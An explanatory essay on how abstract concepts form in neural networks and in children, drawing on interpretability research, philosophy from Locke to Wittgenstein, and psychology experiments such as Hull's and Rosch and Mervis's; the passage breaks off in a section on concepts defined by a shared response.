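# How Abstract Concepts Form in Neural Networks, and How Children's Concept Learning Compares

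## What would it mean for a neural network to have an abstract concept?

A concept lets a learner treat different things as one kind of thing and reason about them together. An abstract concept applies across situations that look different and call for different actions. *Opposite*, for example, applies both to hot and cold and to buying and selling. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how people, especially children, acquire such concepts. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, because nobody writes the concepts into them. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks (mechanistic interpretability), that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to study a network to find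 out whether it has a particular concept.

### From an input to a representation

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) is a mathematical study of how a network learns from four kinds of picture: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A task is a rule that pairs each input with a correct output. In the shape task, the network must give one answer for squares and another for circles, whatever their colour, and in the colour task it must separate red from blue, whatever the shape.

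A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The first layer consists of many units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activity. The activities of all the units in the layer form a new list of numbers, which the next layer processes in the same way. The last layer's numbers are the network's answer.

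The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A procedure called gradient descent works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. Nothing in the procedure refers to squares or redness, so if some pattern inside the network comes to stand for squareness, it does so as a by-product of reducing the loss.

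Language models learn in the same way, taking text as input and predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Barez and colleagues describe the total at any layer as the initial encoding of the text plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Attention heads mainly carry information from one position in the text to another, while other components rework it at each position. Information that an early layer adds can therefore persist, and researchers can look for a concept at any layer.

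A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the internal units. In a layer of 1,000 units, the pattern is 1,000 numbers, which one can picture as a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Inputs that produce similar patterns lie close together. A *direction* in this space specifies how much to raise or lower each unit to move from one point to another. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), training leads a network to separate its inputs along certain directions, and an input's position along such a direction reflects how prominent the corresponding property is in that input.

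The best-known example comes from networks that learned to represent single words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the modern interest in directions partly to a regularity of 2013:

king − queen ≈ man − woman

The step from the list of numbers for "queen" to the list for "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", so a single direction seems to encode gender. This well-known pattern is inconsistent. One widely used set of word representations reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this form, but less than 30% on a larger and more varied test.

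A single unit in a network often responds strongly to several things that have no apparent connection. A common explanation is that networks encode more properties than they have units, so properties have to share units. Researchers therefore look for *features* instead of studying single units. A feature is a component of a network's activity, usually a direction, that responds to one identifiable property of the input. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they raised the feature's activity, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. Barez and colleagues include this kind of effect in their definition of a feature, which has to predict the presence of a concept and also influence what the network does with it.

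Researchers use the word "feature" more loosely than the definition suggests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three things they call features: directions, entries in a dictionary that a separate program learns from the network's activity, and nodes in a diagram of the network's computation. Directions do not cover every case, since some language models arrange the days of the week, which repeat, in a circle that no single direction can capture. It seems safest to treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds for many properties but fails for some.

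### Categories and concepts

A *category* is a set of things that a learner treats alike for some purpose. The red square and the blue square belong to the same category in the shape task, but in the colour task the red square belongs with the red circle instead. A *concept* is the internal representation a learner uses to recognise a category and reason about it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are representations, but some philosophers reject it. On one rival view, a concept is an ability, so having the concept *cat* means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. If that is right, a network's behaviour settles whether it has a concept, and there is little reason to examine its internals. If concepts are representations, we can also ask whether two learners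 who sort things identically use the same kind of internal pattern to do it.

Sorting things into categories is a weak test of having a concept. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l* but need not have any representation of *r* that they can think with. Many theorists also require that a concept combine freely with others, so that someone who can think that birds fly and that fish swim can also think, falsely, that fish fly. Interpretability researchers usually require less. Barez and colleagues treat a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across instances or contexts, even if people have no word for it.

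Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read from the network's activity whether a given square held a black or a white piece, using a classifier that can detect only directions in that activity. It was right 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they tested instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network's activity represented the pieces as *mine* and *yours*. A researcher who had tested only for *black* and *white* might have concluded that the network had no clear concept of who owned which piece.

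The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it, such as typical examples, remembered facts or ideas about causes. A child who has stroked dogs and a network trained only on text about them store very different information, but on this usage, that difference alone does not show that they have different concepts of *dog*.

### Three senses of "abstract"

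"Abstract" can mean general. *Animal* is more abstract than *dog*, and *dog* more than *beagle*, because it covers more things. "Abstract" can also mean relational or impossible to perceive. *Opposite* names a relation between two things, and nobody can see or touch justice. These two meanings are different, but they can seem to go together because a rocking chair has a particular look and furniture in general does not.

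Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, compared two senses of "abstract", general and imperceptible, across 13,518 English nouns. They measured generality by each noun's place in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from broad to narrow, and perceptibility by people's ratings of how abstract or concrete each word was. Narrower words tended to be more concrete, but only weakly, with correlations between about 0.26 and 0.36 depending on the measure. *Monotheism*, for example, was narrow but intangible, while *people* and *ground* were broad but tangible. The ratings are imprecise because people judged words in isolation, and a word like *support* can mean a plank or an act of kindness. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, notes that related concepts can also differ in generality when both are intangible, as *justice* and the more specific *restorative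 justice* do. In a reaction-time study, *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task*, people classified specific words faster than general ones among both abstract and concrete words, which also suggests that the two senses are distinct.

The third sense comes from neuroscience and concerns the format of a representation, not the subject matter of the concept. A learner has an abstract representation of something if it encodes that thing in the same way whatever the context. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, test for this by training a simple classifier to read a property from neural activity under some conditions and then trying it under others. If the classifier still works, the brain represents the property in an abstract format. In an example from Johnston and Fusi (2023), *Abstract representations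 emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, a classifier that has learned to tell red from blue berries of one shape should work without adjustment on berries of another shape. Machine learning researchers usually call such representations "disentangled", and Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, use the two terms interchangeably.

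Here are two ways a layer could represent the coloured shapes, one with two units and one with four.

| Picture | Two units: "square", "red" | Four units, one per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Red circle | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Blue square | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Step from circle to square, in red | 1, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Step from circle to square, in blue | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |

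A network built on either layer could sort all four pictures by shape without error. But in the two-unit layer, the step from circle to square is the same in red as in blue, so the layer's representation of *square* is abstract in the third sense. In the four-unit layer, the red and blue steps are at right angles, so a classifier that learned shape from the red pictures alone would have learned nothing that helps it classify the blue ones. That layer in effect represents *red square* and *blue square* separately. Real networks usually fall between these extremes, and researchers score them by how close to parallel the two steps are.

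Units don't each have to respond to a single property, as they do in the first layer. Bernardi and colleagues point out that individual brain cells rarely do. Rotating the whole arrangement of points makes every unit respond to a mixture of shape and colour, but the steps stay parallel. A layer can also represent shape abstractly while retaining colour. A layer that put all squares at one point and all circles at another would pass the test for shape, but it would be useless for the colour task. The two-unit layer keeps both properties, each in its own direction. Bernardi and colleagues found something similar in monkeys whose task switched, without warning, between two sets of rules. Groups of cells in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex held several properties of the task in an abstract format at once. The claim that an abstract concept leaves out the differences between its instances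 is therefore ambiguous, because the direction for shape leaves out colour even when the layer as a whole retains it.

*Square* is abstract in the third sense but not in the other two. It is a narrow category, and anyone can see whether a thing belongs to it, but a network can encode it identically in every colour. A network can also lack a consistent encoding for a concept that seems abstract in the ordinary sense. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) presented the same relations to two Llama 3.1 models in different formats. For *antonym*, they found internal patterns that stayed much the same whether the prompt was in English or French, and somewhat less so when it was a multiple-choice question. They found no such stable pattern for *previous* and *next*, which seem at least as abstract in the ordinary sense. For these relations,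 the models' activity depended on whether the items came from a familiar list, such as the weekdays, and on whether they were letters or words.

Opiełka and colleagues set a stricter standard than the one in the table. They define an abstract encoding as one that does not change at all when the context changes. Bernardi and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, allow the red square and the blue square to lie at different points, as long as shape makes the same difference in both colours. Both standards concern how consistently a network represents a feature across contexts, and most studies of networks measure something similar. So a network can have a perfectly abstract representation of shape without having anything like the concept of justice.

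*Context* here means anything that varies while the concept stays the same. Colour is a context for shape, and vice versa. The task can also be a context. Suppose one network sorts by either shape or colour, depending on its instructions. We can then ask whether it encodes squareness the same way in both tasks, even though squareness doesn't affect the answer when it sorts by colour. For a language model, contexts include the language of a text and the format of a question.

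On one account, a learner gets from separate cases, like the four-unit layer, to a representation that holds across contexts by keeping what its task-specific categories have in common and dropping the rest. Training does not obviously have to produce such a representation, since the four-unit layer would do for both tasks. Psychologists who study how children learn concepts like justice mostly use "abstract" in the second sense, and *Concepts, abstractness and inner speech* describes such concepts as arriving later than concrete ones, with language as a support. How children form these concepts is a separate question from how networks do, because children learn under different conditions and may either keep what different situations share or take some other route.

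## Why think that abstract concepts are what task-specific categories have in common?

The shared-content account starts with categories that a learner has already formed for particular purposes. For example, a child may have learned which things not to eat, which not to touch, and which to keep away from the baby. Each rule has its own category, and the child could follow all three without noticing any connection between them.

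| Task category | Some members | Properties the members share |
|---|---|---|
| Do not eat | Bleach, toadstools, spoiled meat | Can injure a person; acts when swallowed; could pass for food or drink |
| Do not touch | A hot stove, broken glass, nettles | Can injure a person; acts on the skin; hurts at once |
| Keep away from the baby | Coins, plastic bags, scissors | Can injure a person; fits in a baby's grasp; gives adults little trouble |

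Only "can injure a person" appears on all three lists. If the child keeps that property and drops the rest, the result is the concept *dangerous*.

Stated exactly, the account says this. Suppose a learner has categories C₁ to Cₙ, each for a different task, and let Pᵢ be the set of properties the learner associates with Cᵢ. The content of the abstract concept is then

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

and the concept applies to anything that has every property in that set. Note that the learner intersects lists of properties, not groups of things. Few objects belong to all three of the child's categories, but every object in any of them can injure a person. So can a cliff edge or a fast car, which belong to none of them. The concept therefore covers more than the categories it came from, and a child who has it might keep back from the cliff without a separate rule about cliffs.

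### A stricter and a looser version

Taken literally, the account can fail because of a single example. Parents also tell children not to touch wet paint. If the child's category includes wet paint, then not everything in it can injure someone, and its members no longer share any property in the table.

A looser version avoids this problem by treating the concept as a variable that every task needs. Let z be how likely a thing is to hurt somebody. The right answer in task i depends on z and on whatever else matters for that task, which we can call uᵢ:

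answerᵢ = fᵢ(z, uᵢ)

Wet paint has a low z, but "do not touch" is still the right answer because the paint smears, which is part of u. A learner that has to perform all the tasks could work out z separately for each one, or work it out once and reuse the result. Reuse takes fewer resources, so a learner with limited capacity has some reason to form the concept.

The two versions differ in what happens as the number of tasks grows. On the strict version, another task can only shorten the list of shared properties, so the concept has less content. On the looser version, new tasks tend to bring new variables, so the learner's representations get richer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world, relies on the similar idea that models trained for more tasks need representations that capture more information about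 the world.

The two versions also differ about timing. In the strict version, the task categories must exist before the abstract concept, because the concept is formed from them. In the looser version, a learner that practises all the tasks together could acquire the variable from the start. Studies that train networks on many tasks at once test roughly this possibility.

A variable for danger also gives values to safe things, such as a cushion and a butter knife, while a list of what dangerous things share doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers who find a direction for danger in a network could check whether it also ranks harmless objects sensibly. If it does, the looser version fits better.

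### From Locke to Hull

The English philosopher John Locke described how concepts form by omission in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He wanted to explain how most words can be general when everything that exists is particular. A separate name for each thing would be impossible. Locke describes a child who at first uses "nurse" and "mamma" for two individuals. Later the child notices that many other things resemble them, and forms an idea of what they all share, which gets the name "man". To form this idea, the child adds nothing new, but leaves out what is peculiar to Peter and James, Mary and Jane, and keeps "only what is common to them all". Leaving out more properties leads from *man* to *animal*, and then to still more general ideas.

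Locke's child compares individuals, such as Peter and James. In the shared-content account, the learner makes the same kind of comparison between categories that already serve some purpose. This difference matters because two categories, unlike two people, can call for different actions, as "do not eat" and "keep away from the baby" do.

George Berkeley objected in 1710 that nobody can form the kind of idea Locke described. He argued that anyone who tries to picture a man in general will picture a man of some particular height and colour. He thought a particular idea becomes general by standing for others of its kind, as a line in a geometer's drawing stands for all lines.

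The objection partly applies to networks too. In the two-unit layer for the coloured shapes, no picture is represented as a square without a colour, so Berkeley was right to that extent. But the layer still has a direction that represents shape and not colour. Berkeley similarly conceded in a later edition that a person can consider a figure as a triangle without attending to the particular sizes of its angles.

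The psychologist Clark Hull tested the question experimentally in *Quantitative aspects of the evolution of concepts* (1920). Kendler and Kendler describe the design in *Concept Formation*. College students learned to give one of six sounds in response to each of 36 Chinese characters. All the characters that went with a given sound contained the same component, called a radical, but the students believed they had to memorise 36 separate pairings. Once they could do so without error, Hull showed them new characters containing the same six radicals. Students who had fully extracted the radicals would have known the sound for every new character, while those who had learned only the individual characters would have had to guess.

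On the first trial with the new characters, the students got 27% of the answers right. Guessing evenly among six sounds would give about 17%, so they had learned a little from the earlier characters. They did best when Hull printed the radical in red during training, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant part. Hull also asked students to draw the common radical at different stages of learning. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark Leonard*, the drawings led him to conclude that people form concepts by trial and error.

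Pozo (2009) emphasises in *Hull como psicólogo cognitivo* that Hull deliberately kept the students unaware that they were forming concepts, a procedure that later became standard in research on implicit learning. This makes the result more relevant to neural networks, since they are also trained without instructions to look for common elements.

However, the experiment gives the shared-content account only limited support. Hull had put a common element into every group, so the experiment could not have shown that concepts form without one. Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, criticises early categorisation experiments in general for using simple, artificial stimuli whose classes had shared properties by design. Members of everyday categories may instead be linked by overlapping similarities, or family resemblance, and Hull later proposed a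 way for a concept to cover stimuli with no common element. Students also never had to treat the same radical differently in different tasks, so the experiment tested Locke's comparison of instances more than the comparison of task categories.

### Which similarities should a learner keep?

Every radical in Hull's experiment was a similarity worth noticing, because Hull had chosen it. Outside the laboratory, any two things have countless properties in common, most of them useless for forming concepts. The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer (1923), in *On the theory of the formation of concepts*, argued that this refutes the traditional theory. Cherries and meat are both red, juicy and edible, but grouping them on that basis doesn't produce a useful concept. A learner can't work out which similarities matter by comparison alone, and seems to need the very concept that the comparison was supposed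 to produce.

The table of dangers has the same flaw. Its three lists share only "can injure a person" because whoever wrote them already knew what they should have in common and left out much else that the members share. Everything in the table is also a physical object and can turn up in or near a house. Intersecting complete lists would keep those properties too, and would produce something like the concept *dangerous household object*.

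The shared-content account can partly answer this, unlike Locke's version, because the tasks affect which shared features enter the concept. A child who learns what not to eat gets corrected for eating the wrong things, not for misjudging their weight, so weight is less likely to become part of the concept. More varied tasks also help. A rule against running into the road adds a category whose members aren't found indoors, so being a household thing is no longer common to all the categories and drops out of the concept.

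The answer does not explain why the learner compares these particular tasks. "Do not eat", "do not wear" and "do not post through the letterbox" are also task categories, and some objects belong to all three, but intersecting their property lists would yield little of use. The account therefore needs some way to bring the right tasks together. If the learner groups them because it already sees them all as ways of avoiding danger, it already has the concept it is supposed to form. This is less of a problem for the looser version, because the learner does not have to choose which tasks to compare. If working out z once helps with some tasks and not with others, then pressure to perform well with limited resources can sort the tasks into groups.

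According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), Cassirer's own alternative was that modern scientific concepts are principles that arrange things in a series, rather than common elements that people find by comparing things. For example, someone who keeps only what circles, ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas have in common ends up with very little. But a single number, the eccentricity, orders them all. It is 0 for a circle, between 0 and 1 for other ellipses, 1 for a parabola and more than 1 for a hyperbola. Someone who understands this principle can recover each kind of curve from it. The concept keeps the differences between the curves by describing how they vary, much as z does for dangerous things.

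### Do tasks create concepts or choose among them?

If tasks help decide which similarities count, then learners with different tasks might end up with different concepts. The AI researcher John Wentworth has defended a view that limits how far this can go. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the world itself supports certain compact summaries, and that a wide range of learners will converge on them. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict how it will move the rest of a machine needs little more than its angle of rotation. If X is the full detail of a system and Y is something far away from it, a good abstraction is a summary f(X) that predicts Y as well as the full detail would:

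P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The same summary should work for many choices of Y. This is close to the looser version of the shared-content account, but with distant parts of the world instead of tasks.

In an online discussion of the hypothesis, Kaj Sotala, who has written on how AI systems might learn human concepts, replied that concepts seem quite task-specific. One of Sotala's examples is traditional Polynesian navigation. Sailors going from one island to another imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they travel. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, but it is sometimes wholly imaginary. The navigators had great trouble understanding the bird's-eye maps that the anthropologists took for granted. Both groups needed to know where a boat was, but using different tools had led them to form concepts that did not translate easily.

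Sotala's other example comes from American law, which once held that a landowner owned the space above the land to an indefinite height. When aircraft arrived, this rule would have let owners forbid flights overhead, so the law changed. The old concept of ownership had served people's purposes in owning land. Once it interfered with fast travel, people changed it to serve both those purposes and travel.

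The examples illustrate an argument about reward. Suppose an action in situation s₁ brings a reward, and situations s₂ to s₅ each allow some action that leads to s₁. Sotala expects an organism to form a common concept for s₂ to s₅. Those situations may look different and call for different actions, so the concept would be abstract in the way the shared-content account is meant to explain. For a child, *adult* is a natural concept because adults can help or hinder the child in ways other children cannot.

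Wentworth agreed that values affect which concepts a learner uses. An alien observing Earth with no interest in anything on its surface would probably have no concept of trees. But Wentworth expected the available abstractions to be roughly discrete. A mind can use the concept *tree* or do without it, but there is no continuum of almost-tree concepts it could use instead. On this view, the environment determines which concepts are available, and values determine which of them a mind uses. In response to the legal example, Wentworth said that the rule about airspace had been a poor attempt to define ownership, and that lawmakers had changed the definition without changing the underlying concept.

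Another participant doubted that the menu is discrete. If a picture of a dog is compressed to 100 colours with as little error as possible, the palette depends slightly on how error is measured, how good the algorithm is, and the angle of the photograph. By analogy, a learner's concepts should shift slightly with its values, senses and training. The reply was that slight shifts are harmless. If data points form six clumps, different methods will disagree about the exact edges, and some will find two or three larger groups, but they will not produce a smooth range of answers from six groups to one.

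Neither of Sotala's examples shows whether concepts come from a fixed set or vary continuously. The navigators and the anthropologists may have chosen different concepts from the same set, or their tools may have produced concepts outside any fixed set. A better test would give two learners the same world and slightly different tasks. If Wentworth is right, their concepts should be either nearly identical or clearly different. If concepts vary continuously, small changes in the tasks should produce a range of small differences in the concepts.

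The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes a weaker claim than Wentworth's. It argues that learners converge on an abstraction when they face similar data and similar pressures, but that a change in their design can lead them to form different ones. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both needed to move fast through water, but their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have no spine, evolved a different way to move fast.

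Its main evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier's concept of an apple matches the human one on normal photographs, but a change too faint for people to notice can make it label an apple "toaster". Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Changing these classifiers' labels took alterations that made sense to people, such as turning a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white as snow. Both kinds of classifier were trained on photographs, so much of the difference came from how the network processed them.

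This looks like a problem for the claim that no concept is very close to *apple* without being the same concept. Wentworth could reply that the ordinary classifier had found a crude stand-in, not a natural abstraction. But if so, agreement on normal photographs is weak evidence that a learner has found the natural abstraction.

In the comments, a reader raised essentially Cassirer's worry that clusters depend on how one measures similarity. Colours that are close together on one standard scale can be far apart on another. A defender of natural abstractions replied that the theory uses measures of information, which do not depend on such choices. One can stretch and bend a plot of points from two sources until no clumps are visible and still, in principle, work out which source each point probably came from. This answers the worry about scales, but it does not show that a particular learner,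 with limited data and a particular design, will find the sources.

### Rival accounts

On one rival account, learners get abstract concepts from the statistics of their experience, and tasks play no essential part. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, built a model that learns from sequences. It groups items that often occur together into chunks, such as "red ball" and "blue cup". When different chunks turn up in similar contexts, for example between the same neighbours, it treats them as values of one variable. It then looks for larger patterns that include the variable. This account predicts that an abstract concept will form in a learner that only observes and predicts, and that the concept will follow patterns of occurrence even when they are useless to the learner.

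Language models separate the accounts poorly, even though they begin with a single training objective, predicting text. Predicting the next word of a recipe and of a legal judgment are very different problems, so that one objective may contain thousands of tasks. People also wrote the text, and their categories already reflect human purposes. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current models are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories, rather than on a final set of categories in nature. The extent of the convergence is also in dispute. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes research that questioned what the similarity scores behind the claim mean and found a more complicated picture.

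Another rival account is that learners may pick up broad distinctions first, such as living and non-living, because these account for the largest differences in what they encounter, and only later divide them into finer ones. The general concept then cannot have been extracted from specific categories, since it came before them. The strict version of the shared-content account predicts the opposite order, so measuring a network repeatedly during training could provide evidence against one of these two accounts. The looser version is compatible with both orders.

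Abstract concepts may also be innate or come from language, rather than from the learner's own comparisons. Any innate concepts should appear before the relevant experience and vary little between people who grow up with different tasks. For a network that starts from random weights, the nearest equivalent to an innate concept is a bias in its design. If language supplies the concepts, a learner should acquire them at about the time it learns the words, and a network trained without text should lack them.

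Language cannot be necessary for every kind of concept, because other animals form several kinds that researchers once considered uniquely human, as Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues argue in *Concept Learning in Animals*. It could still be necessary for concepts like *justice*. Telling children to name the relevant property helps them with simple concept-learning tasks, but it is hard to tell why. Kendler and Kendler point out that the word could itself be the cue the children respond to, or it could direct their attention to a property they could already see.

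## Can a concept form when its instances have no feature in common?

On the strict version of the shared-content account, a concept cannot form from instances that have no property in common, and the wet paint example showed that a single instance that doesn't fit can be enough to prevent one from forming. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the instances of some ordinary concepts have no property in common, and his main example was *game*.

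### Games, furniture and fruit

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein compares board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games, and finds many similarities between particular games but none that all of them share. He warns against assuming that they must have something in common because we call them all games, and advises "don't think, but look!" (as reproduced by the Topological Media Lab). He then compares games to members of a family, who may resemble one another in build, eye colour, gait or temperament (quoted in McGinn's *Family Resemblance*). He called this pattern of overlapping and criss-crossing likenesses family resemblance.

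Three games are enough to show how it works.

| Game | Needs other people | Takes place at a table | Has no opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patience, a card game for one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ring-a-ring o' roses, a singing game | Yes | No | Yes |

Chess and patience share the table, chess and ring-a-ring o' roses share the need for other people, and patience and ring-a-ring o' roses share the lack of an opponent. Every pair overlaps, but if A, B and C stand for the three properties, the intersection of all three games is empty:

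{A, B} ∩ {B, C} ∩ {A, C} = ∅

All three are activities with rules, but so are weddings and court cases, so having rules doesn't distinguish games from other activities. The rows could be task categories instead of games. A learner who compared any two rows would find a shared feature that the third lacks.

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) looked for common properties in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each category had 20 members, from obvious ones like *chair* to doubtful ones like *telephone*. 400 students each listed attributes for one item from each category, with a minute and a half per item. Two judges then removed clearly false attributes and added those that students had listed for one item but missed for another.

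In four of the categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two, none was. Three of those four shared attributes also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" does for fruit, so they did little to distinguish members from non-members. The categories were held together by a large number of attributes that some members had and others lacked.

Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by how many of the 20 members had it, and added up the attribute scores for each item. Items with high totals tended to be the ones people had rated as the best examples of the category. In further experiments with invented categories of letter strings, people learned the members that had the most overlap with other members more easily and identified them faster. Overlap therefore seems to affect how people learn a category, as well as how they describe it afterwards.

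The ratings do not show that these categories lack definitions. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) points out that a crime can have more and less typical cases even though the law defines it exactly. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, for example, a jury must be sure that the goods were stolen, that the accused had them, and that the accused knew they were stolen. The attribute lists are better evidence, but students may fail to think of a common property in 90 seconds. Hampton had earlier interviewed people in depth about eight category terms, and found that only half of the terms had features that every member must have. The people interviewed could not say which features those were. So some everyday concepts do have a common core, but asking people is a poor way to find out which ones do.

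A concept without a common core need not be complicated. Give each property in the table of games the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The rule

a + b + c ≥ 2

then accepts all three games and rejects anything with only one of the properties. A single unit in a network can apply this rule, since it only has to add up its inputs and respond when the sum is high enough. People find rules of the "two out of three" kind hard to discover, according to Hampton, although they easily learn to sort patterns of dots by their resemblance to a typical pattern. A network could therefore have a clear direction for *game* even if the games have no single property in common. Whether it would learn such a direction is another matter.

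### What networks learn from partial overlap

*Modelling concrete and abstract concepts using brain-constrained deep neural networks* (Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller, 2021) compares how a network learns concepts with and without features common to all their instances. The network imitated 12 areas of the human cortex with 15,000 artificial cells. It had no task and received no corrections. Its connections changed through Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

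Each concept had three instances, and each instance was a pattern of active cells in two input areas, one for vision and one for hand movements. For *hammer*, the instances would be three different hammers. For *democracy*, they might be a session of parliament, a show of hands in a small room and someone casting a ballot. The network received no pictures of these things. The examples are only a way to interpret the patterns, which differed in how they overlapped. The researchers treat full overlap as the mark of a concrete concept and partial overlap as the mark of an abstract one, with many concepts in between, so their definition of "abstract" already includes family resemblance.

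| In each input area | Concrete concept | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|
| Active cells per instance | 12 | 12 |
| Cells common to all three instances | 6 | 0 |
| Cells common to each pair only | 0 | 4 |
| Cells unique to each instance | 6 | 4 |
| Different cells across the three instances | 24 | 24 |

After 4,000 presentations of each pattern, every instance had its own cell assembly, a group of strongly connected cells spread across many areas. Some cells were shared between instances of the same concept. In the central areas, where signals from vision and movement meet, concrete concepts had 42.3% more shared cells than in the input areas, while abstract concepts had 21.1% fewer. Abstract concepts had twice as many shared cells as concrete ones in the input areas, so the two kinds had similar numbers in the central areas. But abstract concepts also had many more central cells that responded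 to only one instance, so shared cells made up a smaller proportion of the total.

Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller tentatively explain this by competition between cells. A cell that belongs to all three instances is active whenever any of them appears, so it comes to suppress cells that belong to only one. In an abstract concept, no cell is active often enough to do this. The shared cells also get more training, but this does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the concrete concepts showed the same pattern after half as much training.

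This suggests that a learner that only registers what occurs together will form a weaker concept when the instances have no common core. It's less clear that family resemblance itself is the cause. Any two instances of a concrete concept shared six of their 12 input cells, while two instances of an abstract concept shared only four, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the kind of overlap from the effect of the amount. They also didn't test whether the network could use either kind of concept for anything. The network had no word or other signal to indicate that three instances belonged together, whereas children usually hear a word, which the researchers suggest may make up for the missing core.

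In *Can Abstract Categories Be Represented by Shared Features in Concept Bottleneck Models?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can learn categories from shared perceptual features. A concept bottleneck model first describes an image using features people can understand, such as fur or four legs, and then classifies it from that description alone. The model learned four everyday categories with high accuracy from 12 narrower classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

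Four categories is a small test, but *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also grouped all 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 broader categories, such as *dog*. Its model put 81.5% of photographs in the right category. A comparable network that did not have to identify nameable features first scored 82.5%, so relying on those features lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

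These results don't show that all dogs have a feature in common, because the model would do well even if dogs merely resembled one another. Its last step is a weighted sum of features, much like the rule for games, so a dog can score highly enough without any particular feature. The model also relied on GPT-4, a language model, which formed the 61 categories and proposed features for recognising them.

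*Dog* is not very abstract either. The researchers left out *animal* because it relies on "vague or non-visual properties", such as being alive, so visible features are unlikely to be enough for *democracy*.

### A shared relation

A goldfish, a tortoise and a dog look very different, but all three can be pets. *Categorization in the Wild* (2019) describes evidence that people represent *pet* by less visible features, such as keeping company and living in the house. Both features concern the animal's relation to people, so they would be hard to find by studying its body. This suggests, in reply to Wittgenstein, that instances which seem to have nothing in common may share a relation that a list of parts and appearances leaves out.

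Relations can be the same even when every object is different. An example in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) uses sets of pictures that follow the pattern ABA with different objects. Suppose one row shows a dog, a cat and the same dog, and another shows a cup, a shoe and the same cup. The rows have no object in common, but comparing the objects within each row gives identical results:

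| Comparison | Dog, cat, dog | Cup, shoe, cup |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Different | Different |
| Second and third | Different | Different |
| First and third | Same | Same |

If relations between objects count as properties, then the instances do have something in common, which is the whole pattern of relations. A relational bottleneck is a network design that passes on only the results of comparing objects and leaves out their shapes and colours. It is meant to help the network learn the pattern from few examples and apply it to objects it has never encountered.

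The design works by restricting the learner to relations from the start. Without this restriction, a learner has to pick out the useful relations from a great many useless ones. This is Cassirer's objection applied to relations instead of similarities.

*Democracy* may well be a relational concept. A show of hands and a ballot box look different, but both give people a say in how they are governed. The simulated cortex couldn't represent this relation directly because the researchers gave it only sensory and motor features, so its difficulty with partial overlap doesn't count against the reply. It is harder to find a relation that all games share. Enjoyment doesn't define them, because people do many other things for enjoyment and some people play chess for a living.

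### A shared response

Things can also belong together because of what a learner should do about them. If several categories call for the same response, the learner has a reason to join them even if they have nothing else in common. The resulting concept is a union of categories. Something falls under it by belonging to any one of them:

C = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

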